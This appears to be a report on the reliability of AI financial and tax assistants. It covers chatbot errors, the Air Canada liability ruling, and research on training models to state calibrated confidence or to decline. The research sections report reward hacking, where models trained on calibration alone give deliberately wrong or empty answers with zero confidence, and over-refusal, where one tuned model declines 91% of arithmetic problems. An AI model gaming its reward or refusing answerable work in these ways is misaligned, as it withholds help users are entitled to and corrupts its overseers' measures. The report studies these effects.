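Fowler asked where a daughter should file taxes if she goes to college in another state. She has to file in the college's state only if she earns income there. H&R Block's assistant answered that she had to file in both states, while TurboTax's gave irrelevant information about tax credits and filing extensions. Accounting Today's *Intuit, H&R Block tax AIs critiqued on accuracy* gives two more examples. TurboTax's assistant answered a question about tax credits for a new air conditioner with information about education expenses. H&R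 Block's wrongly applied the wash-sale rule to cryptocurrency. That rule stops investors from claiming a loss on shares they quickly buy back.

TurboTax's assistant was more likely to give an irrelevant answer, which a user can notice. H&R Block's was more likely to give a relevant answer with made-up information, which is harder to spot and therefore probably more dangerous.

Intuit said its assistant had been looking for answers first in an older self-help system, and the company switched it to a more advanced search. When Fowler tested it again, he got many more correct answers, but a quarter of the responses were still irrelevant. The improvement suggests that the original search had caused much of the problem, although an informal test before and after one change can't prove it.

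H&R Block replied that rephrasing the questions, or asking them during the program's guided interview, produced more accurate answers. That may be true, but a customer who does not know the rule is unlikely to know which wording will produce an answer that includes it.

Both companies disputed that errors were common. Intuit said it had not found a significant number of people having problems, but that number depends partly on how many people noticed an error. H&R Block's staff monitored questions and feedback every day, which is a better source than complaints. In Shaw, *Do Not 'Solely Rely' on AI Tax Advice, Says Taxpayer Advocate*, the company states that its evaluation of customers' conversations did not suggest a significant number of incorrect or irrelevant answers. It does not say how many conversations it checked or how many it found wrong, so its statement cannot be compared with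 the Korean estimate.

In June 2024, the US National Taxpayer Advocate, Erin Collins, advised people not to rely solely on tax advice from AI. She noted that the IRS's own chatbots could give only predetermined responses. TurboTax has since changed further, and AARP describes a version that checks the customer's return for problems, such as a missing lender's name, gives more tailored answers and lets the customer contact a human expert. Fowler's results therefore don't show how accurate either product is now.

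Tax firms offer protections that general chatbots normally do not. Both companies guarantee the accuracy of a customer's final return, and they told Fowler that they would help anyone audited because of their AI's bad advice. A customer can use such a guarantee without suing, but only after somebody notices the error. If the assistant fails to mention a credit, the tax authority has little reason to contact the customer about the overpayment.

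### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date.

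The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, under which the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within a week and spent months asking for a partial refund. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada did not pay the refund.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". The idea of a separate entity was Rivers's reading of the defence, though PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) and other accounts attribute it to the airline. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible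 for everything on the site.

Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers answered that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, or to check them against each other. Rivers rejected the airline's remaining defence, which relied on its contract terms, because the airline never supplied the relevant ones.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The damages appear to be $20 too low because of two arithmetic errors. The fares and taxes listed in the decision give damages of $670.88.

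The decision does not establish that the false promise was an AI hallucination, as later accounts often describe it, because Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT was released, so somebody may well have scripted the incorrect reply. Liability would be the same either way, because Rivers treated the chatbot's reply like any other text on the website.

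### How far the ruling reaches a bank

Moffatt won by proving negligent misrepresentation, a claim with five parts. The right-hand column sets out how a claim against a bank might differ.

| What the customer must prove | What Rivers found | Possible difference for a bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company owed a duty of care | The airline and Moffatt had a commercial relationship | Probably none, if the person is a customer |
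| The statement was untrue or misleading | The reply conflicted with the airline's policy | None, but the customer needs a record of the chat |
| The company was negligent | Air Canada did not take reasonable care over accuracy | The bank might produce test results and monitoring records |
| The customer reasonably relied on the statement | Moffatt had no reason to doubt it | A clear warning beside the answer might weaken this |
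| Relying on it caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at full fare | The customer might have paid the disputed fee anyway |

Negligence is the hardest part to predict when the assistant is a language model. A bank could argue that it tested the assistant carefully and that no test can remove every error. But if its own tests found hallucinations in a fifth of answers and it left the assistant running unchanged, the customer could use the test records against it.

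It is also uncertain whether a warning would protect a company. Rivers's view that customers need not double-check a company's website weighs against relying on a general notice that AI can make mistakes. But Air Canada did not raise such a notice as a defence, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether one would have helped. A bank might also succeed with the contract defence if it actually produced its terms, unless consumer law limited them.

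The ruling has little formal authority. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and Lerners LLP's *It Was My Chatbot Not Me* puts the tribunal's small-claims limit at $5,000. Many mistakes about mortgages or pensions would cost more than that, and claims over them would have to be brought elsewhere. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental development of existing law on companies' pre-programmed tools. That is probably why it would be persuasive in other countries, since holding a company to what it publishes on its own website requires no new theory of AI.

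Banks also have duties that do not depend on negligence, such as the UK requirement to be clear, fair and not misleading. In its 2023 report, the CFPB said that chatbots must comply with all applicable federal consumer financial laws, and that a wrong answer may break the law when a bank is legally required to give accurate information.

### Complaints about banks and about general chatbots

UK bank customers can usually avoid court by complaining first to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances. In the service's *DRN-5841033*, a Santander customer without access to a credit card asked the bank's automated chatbot for the card number but did not get it. The bank later supplied the number and apologised but rejected the complaint. In *DRN-5940602*, a customer complained that Halifax's chat service had given incorrect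 information during a dispute over a £196 payment for a holiday let, though that chat may have been with staff.

The ombudsman's complaints process is the same whether a person or a program made the mistake, but a mistake does not guarantee compensation. When HSBC gave a customer incorrect information about an account-switching offer, the ombudsman noted in *DRN-5892353* that the bank had quickly clarified the matter in its response to the complaint. In *DRN-5671811*, a Barclays customer worried that the bank was also giving other customers incorrect information. The ombudsman replied that the service's role was not to regulate or punish banks, and did not ask Barclays to do anything further. So even after a successful complaint, an assistant may keep giving customers the same answer unless the bank or the FCA acts.

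A person misled by a general chatbot has fewer options. The FCA regards these chatbots as outside its remit, so the ombudsman would not normally take the complaint. The person could try a claim under general law, but the chatbot's maker did not sell them the financial product and usually warns that answers may be wrong. According to the CFPB's 2023 report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing that users need to be responsible for verifying what models say. Rivers, by contrast, wrote that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to double-check information from one part of its website against another.

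If a bank's own assistant accepted the false £25,000 ISA allowance from the Which? test and a customer lost money by exceeding the real one, the customer could show the conversation to the bank and then to the ombudsman. Someone who got the same answer from ChatGPT would probably have to take OpenAI to court, and few people would do that over a small loss.

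## Experiments in training models to state their confidence

*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) was an early demonstration of this kind of training. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to write a confidence level for its answers, using its average accuracy on similar questions as the target. If the model got 70% of one type of question right, it learned to write 70% on every question of that type. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that questions of the same type can differ in difficulty. Most later methods therefore also use whether each individual answer was right.

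### A reward for accuracy and calibration

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward in an otherwise standard form of reinforcement learning. In the standard form, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and the reward is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the new version, the model also writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with its answer, followed by a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

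$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81.

Suppose the answer has a true probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is

$$\begin{aligned} E[R] &= p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] \\ &= p - \bigl[(p-q)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] \\ &= p^2 - (p-q)^2 \end{aligned}$$

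Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = p$. The expected reward is therefore highest, at $p^2$, when the stated confidence equals the true probability. If $p = 0.6$, the expected reward is 0.36 for stating 60% confidence, 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 for stating 100%, and 0 for stating 0%.

The new reward still favors accuracy because its expected value, $p^2$, rises with $p$. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance. However, the new reward gives a model less incentive than the standard reward does to improve on questions it nearly always gets wrong. Raising the chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds less than 0.01 to the expected reward, while raising it from 85% to 90% adds almost 0.09. Under the standard reward, either improvement adds 0.05.

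### Why rewarding calibration alone fails

Without the first term, a model that honestly reports its confidence $p$ in an answer earns an expected reward of $-p(1-p)$. This is −0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, but zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong and is given with zero confidence. The model therefore does best on any uncertain question by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

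Damani and colleagues took a model that answered 63% of questions correctly and continued its training with the calibration term alone. The model began to write empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy fell to 0%, but its calibration error also fell to zero, the best possible score.

Adding a reward for correctness prevents deliberately wrong answers only if the calibration penalty cannot outweigh it. *Rewarding Doubt* (2026) uses the logarithmic score, which penalizes a stated confidence $q$ by $-\log q$ when the answer is right and $-\log(1-q)$ when it is wrong. This is also a proper scoring rule, but the penalty has no upper limit. If a developer subtracted it from the standard reward, an honest model with less than about a 65% chance of being right would lose points on average. It would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

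Damani and colleagues tested this with a five-option guessing game in which the model could give an invalid answer if it was unsure. The logarithmic-score version gave the invalid answer almost every time and got 0% right, while the Brier-score version got 34% right with a calibration error of 0.02. On ordinary factual questions, the logarithmic-score version did not collapse and was only slightly worse than the Brier-score version, so the risk of collapse depends on the task.

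Another safeguard is to apply the calibration reward only to the part of the output that contains the analysis and confidence. In tests, this kept accuracy at 62%, but the calibration error was 0.08, higher than with the combined reward.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other datasets of general knowledge, science and maths.

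| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: right | Other datasets: calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Standard reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Standard reward, plus a second model that rates each answer | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, and the small drop in accuracy was within sampling error. Training a model on 15,000 maths problems in a second experiment had a similar result. Calibration error on maths was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 with the standard one, and accuracy was almost the same.

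The results on unfamiliar questions matter more to a firm whose customers ask about things outside the training set. On these questions, the average calibration error was 0.21, which is less than half the error with the standard reward but still large. The model erred in opposite directions on different tests. On SimpleQA's hard factual questions, it was right 12% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.34, mostly from overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, an easier multiple-choice test, it was right 91% of the time with an error of 0.30. Accuracy that high leaves little room for overconfidence, so the model must have been far too cautious. The standard model's error on CommonsenseQA was 0.09, but only because it stated 85% to 100% confidence on everything.

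The trained model's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. Its AUROC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 elsewhere, compared with 0.50 (chance level) for the standard model.

When asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, all three versions gave a wrong name. The correct answer was Annick Bricaud. The untrained model stated 95% confidence and the standard one 100%. The model with the combined reward stated 25%, after noting that the person it had named was not well known in oceanography. The reward encourages low-confidence answers like this one, because $p^2$ is never negative and so an honest guess is never worse than a score of zero. A firm would have to decide separately how to handle an answer given with 25% confidence.

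Training improves a model's calibration far more than asking it to reflect on its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues instructed the standard model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained with the combined reward to skip this analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the standard model's. Skipping the analysis also halved the length of its replies, which could save money for a firm that pays per token.

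The training can have odd side effects. One maths-trained version of the model first learned from 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis. It had the best calibration, but its accuracy outside maths was 44%, compared with 51% for the version without those examples. The researchers read its replies and found that it often worked out the right answer but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding an instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 50%.

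The gains also varied between models. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had a calibration error of 0.09 when trained with the combined reward, compared with 0.38 with the standard reward. The newer Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.23 with the combined reward and 0.36 with the standard one.

### Cheaper alternatives, and a marker for doubt

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a right answer with $2q - q^2$ and a wrong one with $-q^2$, which is algebraically the same reward as the one above. Its contribution was to compare this reward with simpler methods on five sets of factual questions.

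| Method | Exactly right | Calibration error | Wrong answers with confidence above 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 24.4% | 0.340 | 39.7% |
| Rescaling its confidence afterwards | 24.5% | 0.166 | 53.4% |
| Fine-tuning on example confidence levels | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with the reward above | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

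Reinforcement learning did best on all three measures. But only about a quarter of the answers were right, so a model could get good figures in the last two columns by stating low confidence on everything. Guo and colleagues report that the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers also widened, which suggests that the model did more than that. A separate, less favourable breakdown in the same paper classes 35% of the trained model's errors as confidently wrong, down from 92%, but the paper defines "confidently wrong" in two different ways.

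They also trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. A final confidence score comes too late to influence the answer, while a marker lets the system stop and look something up. The reward was 5 points for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If writing the marker does not change the answer, it pays when

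$$3.5p > 5p - 2(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < \frac{4}{7} \approx 57\%$$

After training, 59% of wrong answers came with a marker, up from 38%. Accuracy also rose from 18% to 29%, probably because the model more often wrote the final answer line that the grading program looked for, rather than because it knew more. The untrained model wrote that line only 59% of the time, and the trained model almost always did. Among replies that included it, accuracy was roughly 30% before training and 29% after.

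Either signal could trigger a document search. With the confidence score as the trigger, the system searched on 48% of questions and got 41.6% exactly right, compared with 28.4% for a baseline that searched every time.

Training the model to state its confidence changed the probabilities of the confidence digits but left the internal activations almost unchanged, which suggests that the model already held information about its reliability and learned to express it. This fits the financial tests in *Confidently Wrong*, where a probe of the activations found errors that the model's output did not reveal.

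### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that putting both goals in one reward makes them interfere. Suppose a model is overconfident, and its more confident answers are right more often. A training step that improves accuracy favours those answers, which raises the average confidence when it is already too high. A step that improves calibration pushes the other way. In symbols, the two directions satisfy

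$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial q}\,\text{Cov}(c, q) < 0$$

where $\ell$ is the calibration loss. Its slope is positive when confidence is too high, and the covariance is positive when confident answers are right more often, so the product is negative. This is compatible with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best final behaviour rather than the steps towards it.

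The proposed solution rewards each part of the output separately. The reasoning and answer earn the standard reward. The penalty on the stated confidence grows with its distance from a target. That target is a weighted average of the model's accuracy across its group of attempts at the question and the score for the attempt itself, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If five of eight attempts are right and the two have equal weight, the target is 81% for each right attempt and 31% for each wrong one.

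The theorem supporting this design assumes a proper scoring rule, but the training uses the absolute distance from the target, which is not one. In the example, a model that cannot tell its right attempts from its wrong ones minimizes its loss by stating 81% confidence every time, although only 62.5% of the attempts are right.

The method nevertheless worked fairly well in practice. These are averages over five maths benchmarks for Qwen3-8B.

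| Training | Right | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Standard reward | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Combined reward | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The model trained on the standard reward reached 60.4% accuracy when it did not have to state its confidence, so the paper concludes that the combined reward lowers accuracy by about four points. Compared with a model trained on the standard reward that also has to state its confidence, the loss is only about one point. On programming tasks, separate rewards cut the calibration error from 0.287 to 0.175 with no loss of accuracy.

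Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) did not find this accuracy loss in a later comparison, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B on a similar set of maths problems with each of these methods. On eight maths benchmarks, accuracy was 64.2% with the standard reward, 65.3% with the combined reward and 64.7% with separate rewards. Compared with the combined reward, separate rewards had a slightly lower calibration error on maths (0.122 against 0.145) and a slightly higher one on eight general benchmarks (0.324 against 0.312). The two goals may conflict at individual training steps, but these results give little evidence that the conflict greatly reduces final accuracy.

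### Training on all confidence levels at once

Reinforcement learning needs many sampled answers to each question. ConfTuner, the method that Li and colleagues developed, needs only one. The model answers a question and is about to write a whole number from 0 to 100 as its confidence. At that point it has a probability $w_i$ of writing each number $i$, and the training loss is the average Brier score over all of them:

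$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i \left(c - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

If the answer is wrong, a stated confidence of 99 has a loss of 0.98 and a stated confidence of 5 has a loss of 0.0025, so training moves probability from 99 to 5. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right.

Training three models on just 2,000 HotpotQA questions took four minutes on four graphics processors. The table shows calibration error before and after training.

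| Model | HotpotQA | Average of four other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |

Llama's results were impressive for so little training, but Qwen remained badly overconfident. As in the other experiments, two of the three models were worse calibrated on unfamiliar questions than on the kind used in training. Qwen was the exception because it did so badly on HotpotQA.

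Li and colleagues also asked the trained Llama model to express its uncertainty in ordinary language, and it wrote phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken". GPT-4o converted these into percentages. The average calibration error over all five datasets was 0.15, compared with 0.11 when the model wrote numbers.

ConfTuner may also help a firm that rents a model and cannot retrain it. Li and colleagues trained the small Llama model to rate answers from GPT-4o. Llama's ratings had an average calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own ratings. But their AUROC was only 0.63, up from 0.59, so they would be a weak guide to which answers to send to staff.

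### Confidence that stays near the top of the scale

A lack of low-confidence answers before training may explain the weak results for Qwen. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from three newer open models before any confidence training. The models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of the answers, and their wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as their right ones. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes, so a model that almost never writes "30%" has little chance to learn when 30% would be correct.

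Their analysis makes this precise. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model writes confidence level $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for writing it, and $J$ the average expected reward over all levels. The training signal for level $i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose the true chance of being right is 30% and the model states its confidence as either "95%" or "30%". The training signal towards "30%" is about 0.0004 if the model writes "30%" once in a thousand answers, but about 0.04, roughly 90 times stronger, if it does so once in ten.

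The same formula applies to ConfTuner, although Wang and colleagues did not test it. ConfTuner's loss covers all 101 numbers, which removes the randomness of sampling, but the signal for each number is still proportional to the probability the model already gives it. This could explain why Qwen2.5-7B improved much less than Llama, though the ConfTuner experiments do not establish the cause.

When they trained Qwen3-8B with the combined reward themselves, its calibration error fell, but it kept using only a few confidence levels. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

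Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the full confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. For each training question, the model writes 50 answers. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the share of the 50 that were right and that answer's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The researchers replace the confidence stated in each answer with this target and select equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. The model then learns to state confidence from all the selected examples but learns reasoning only from those with right answers, so it does not learn to imitate its mistakes.

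The table shows the effect of adding this stage before three kinds of reinforcement learning, with eight benchmarks in each group.

| Reinforcement learning method | Calibration error, maths | Calibration error, general questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combined reward | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.312 → 0.182 |
| Separate rewards | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.324 → 0.173 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.240 → 0.189 |

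Accuracy rose slightly in every case. The extra stage also improved AUROC, which for the combined reward went from 0.82 to 0.86 on maths and from 0.69 to 0.71 on general questions. The untrained model scored only 0.72 on maths, so the combined reward had already improved AUROC there without the extra stage, and the problem was less severe than the paper's account of the training run suggests.

CalibSFT alone cut the calibration error on general questions from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61, so the model became less overconfident without getting better at identifying its errors. Even the best combination left a calibration error of about 0.17 on these questions.

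The choice of scale also affected calibration. With the combined reward and CalibSFT, calibration error on maths was 0.086 when the model could write any whole percentage and 0.159 when it had to choose "low", "medium" or "high".

### Transfer to financial questions

None of these experiments trained or tested a model on financial questions. The questions came from general knowledge, science, maths and programming, and most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The results suggest that developers can train a small model to state well-calibrated confidence on the kind of question it trained on. On other kinds, training usually reduced the error, but it often stayed near 0.2, and a bank could not assume that it would be lower on its customers' questions.

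The closest evidence from finance is discouraging. In *Confidently Wrong*, a probe trained to detect errors on one set of questions about company reports did noticeably worse on another. A probe is different from a model trained to state its confidence, but both have to learn which signs of error carry over from one kind of question to another.

The first difficulty is marking the training answers reliably, which every method above requires. Damani and colleagues found that mistakes by the checking program could destabilise training even in maths, so they kept only problems with numerical answers. A bank could similarly use questions about fees, tax limits and repayment sums. But nobody can mark an answer to "Should I combine my pensions?" when the model gives it, and the outcome may take 20 years to appear.

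Staff could mark such answers against a checklist instead, but the model would then learn to state its chance of satisfying the checklist. Under a rule like Saturn's, which fails any answer with a missing item, a well-calibrated model might state 43% confidence in an answer in which every statement is true. A customer would probably read that as a warning that the answer was false.

Calibration can also deteriorate when rules change, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence and 950 are right. In April, new tax limits make 100 of those 950 answers wrong. The model still states 95% confidence, but only 85% of its answers are now right. It states the same confidence for the 100 outdated answers as for the rest because training rewarded it for high confidence in them.

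A firm can test for this if the answers can be checked. It could train on one tax year's questions and test on the next year's, and it could leave one product, such as mortgages, out of training and test on that too. ConfTuner used 2,000 questions, so a first trial may not need to be large. The firm should look at the results for each product separately, because overconfidence on one and excessive caution on another could produce a reasonable average.

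Such a test does not help when the right answer depends on the customer. Suppose 100 people ask whether they should put their money in a one-year savings account that allows no withdrawals, and the account suits 70 of them. If the model knows nothing else about them, "yes, 70% confident" is perfectly calibrated, but it is the wrong answer for someone who needs the money in three months to pay a tax bill. The model could find this out by asking when the customer needs the money, but these training methods reward only a final answer and its confidence, so they give it no incentive to ask.

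## Experiments in training models to decline or qualify an answer

A model trained to state its confidence still answers every question. Other methods teach the model to decline when it is likely to be wrong, or to flag the doubtful part of a longer reply. Declining prevents errors but also withholds answers that would have been right, so an evaluation needs to count both.

### Learning from examples of doubt

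The first approach was supervised. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) compared a model's answers to every training question with the correct ones. It then fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. In a variant that doesn't check answers for correctness, the model answered each question ten times, and "I am unsure" was added to the half of the questions with the least consistent answers.

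Three open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, trained to express uncertainty, declined 87% to 99% of questions with no valid answer, such as those about invented concepts. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same models declined only 1% to 35%, even though the prompt allowed them to refuse. But the test sets contain only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would score 100%.

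Results on answerable questions were mixed. On unfamiliar topics in one set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model was much better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones than after ordinary fine-tuning, while the 7-billion-parameter model was slightly worse.

### A separate reward for declining

Reinforcement learning can score three outcomes instead of two. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering pays when

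$$p\,r_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{wrong}} > r_{\text{decline}}$$

so the model should decline whenever $p$ is below

$$t = \frac{r_{\text{decline}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}$$

With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, the threshold $t$ is 50%. If a wrong answer scores −$L$ instead, $t$ is $L/(1+L)$, which is the penalty rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. A developer who wants a threshold of 90% can either raise the penalty for a wrong answer to 9 or leave it at 1 and give 0.8 points for declining. These are equivalent because the training method subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each reward and divides by the group's spread, which removes any difference in shift or scale.

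Comparing attempts within a group also means that the same reward for declining can make declining more or less likely, depending on the other attempts. If a correct answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1, a model that declines once and answers wrongly three times gets an average reward of −0.75. Declining scored above average, so training makes it more likely. If the other three answers are correct, the average is 0.75 and training makes declining less likely. When declining and answering wrongly both score −1, training on a group that contains only those two responses favors neither.

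The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| A version of R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, two outcomes | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, three outcomes | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

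The model trained with the two-outcome reward gave the most right answers and almost never declined. The model trained with the three-outcome reward made half as many errors but gave about four fewer right answers in every 100. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, it declined 84.5% and got the rest wrong.

The trained behavior also appeared on three other sets of factual questions that the model had not trained on. Across all four sets, wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%, and right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%. Without retrieved documents, wrong answers fell by a similar amount, but right answers also fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. Training can therefore teach a model when to decline, but right answers increased only when the model had retrieved documents.

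Supervised examples transferred badly to arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the untrained model got 83% right. The R-Tuning version declined 91% of the problems and got 2% right. Learning to decline was probably not the only cause, since ordinary fine-tuning, with no "I don't know" examples, also cut accuracy to 16%. Both methods used training answers that showed no working. A third supervised version, trained on the model's own written reasoning, got 80% right, and the three-outcome model got 85%. A bank that fine-tunes an assistant on short factual replies should check that the assistant can still calculate a repayment.

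### Moving the threshold

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining. The threshold column below uses the formula above, and the last column shows wrong answers as a share of all answers given.

| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of answers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 32% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |
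| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 24% |

The model declined more as the reward rose, as the formula predicts, but it did not apply the threshold accurately. If it had answered only when its chance of being right exceeded 75%, well under 25% of its answers should have been wrong, but 24% were. The reward determines how cautious a model should be, but the model can apply the threshold correctly only if it has a good estimate of its own accuracy.

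Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for declining is best, but this depends on their main measure, right answers minus wrong ones, which also gives a declined question no value. If each declined question counted as half a point, the most cautious version would win, 51.6 to 49.2. If each wrong answer subtracted 9 points, all three versions would score far below zero, with the most cautious at about −92 points per 100 questions. They did not try a reward that implies a 90% threshold.

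### The trade between errors and coverage

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. It then learns to decline the 200 it is least sure of, 110 of which it would have got wrong. That leaves 800 answers with 90 errors, so the error rate falls from 20% to 11.25%. But the assistant now answers only 80% of the questions, and customers lose 90 answers that would have been right.

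The improvement comes entirely from declining questions the model was more likely to get wrong. Declining 200 questions at random would have removed about 40 errors, leaving 160 in 800 answers, which is still an error rate of 20%.

The earlier example, in which a right answer is worth £10 to a customer and a wrong one costs £90, can show whether the trade is worth making. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which the assistant declines another 200 questions, 40 of which it would have got wrong.

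| Declined | Answered | Wrong | Error rate | Right answers lost | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 0 | −£10,000 |
| 200 | 800 | 90 | 11.25% | 90 | −£1,000 |
| 400 | 600 | 50 | 8.3% | 250 | £1,000 |

After the first 200 refusals, the assistant is right 88.75% of the time but still does slightly more harm than good, because at these costs it must be right at least 90% of the time to break even. If it also declines the next 200 questions, it does more good than harm, even though four in five of those answers would have been right and the assistant would seem needlessly unhelpful to those customers.

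These calculations leave out the cost of handling declined questions. The second 200 refusals gain £10 each, so they are worthwhile only if the net cost of handling each one is below £10. A firm whose customers can reach staff quickly and cheaply can therefore justify a more cautious assistant than a firm whose customers wait an hour on the phone.

If the assistant is least sure about small or unusual products, customers who hold them will be refused more often than others. An overall coverage of 80%, meaning that the assistant answers 80% of all questions, will not show this difference.

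### Reasoning training can discourage declining

A model should decline many questions or ask for more details, however much it knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions, including ones that rest on false premises, lack necessary details, ask for opinions, or have answers that may have changed since training. All of these types occur in finance. For example, "How much can I borrow?" leaves out the customer's salary, and the £25,000 ISA question rests on a false premise.

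Researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, and counted a reply as abstaining if it expressed doubt, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem with the question. Performance ranged from nearly perfect on questions with no known answer to nearly zero on medical questions that left out details about the patient. Those medical questions are probably the closest match to a financial question from a customer who doesn't mention a tax bill or a planned house purchase. Larger models did little better, and Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average score.

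Training two models to reason in steps made them worse at abstaining. Their abstention on questions that called for it was 24% lower on average than that of the ordinary models they were built from. It fell even on maths problems, which reasoning models train on heavily. Researchers had removed information needed to solve these problems, and the models often invented it. Letting one of the models reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems but did not improve its abstention, and made it worse on some sets of questions.

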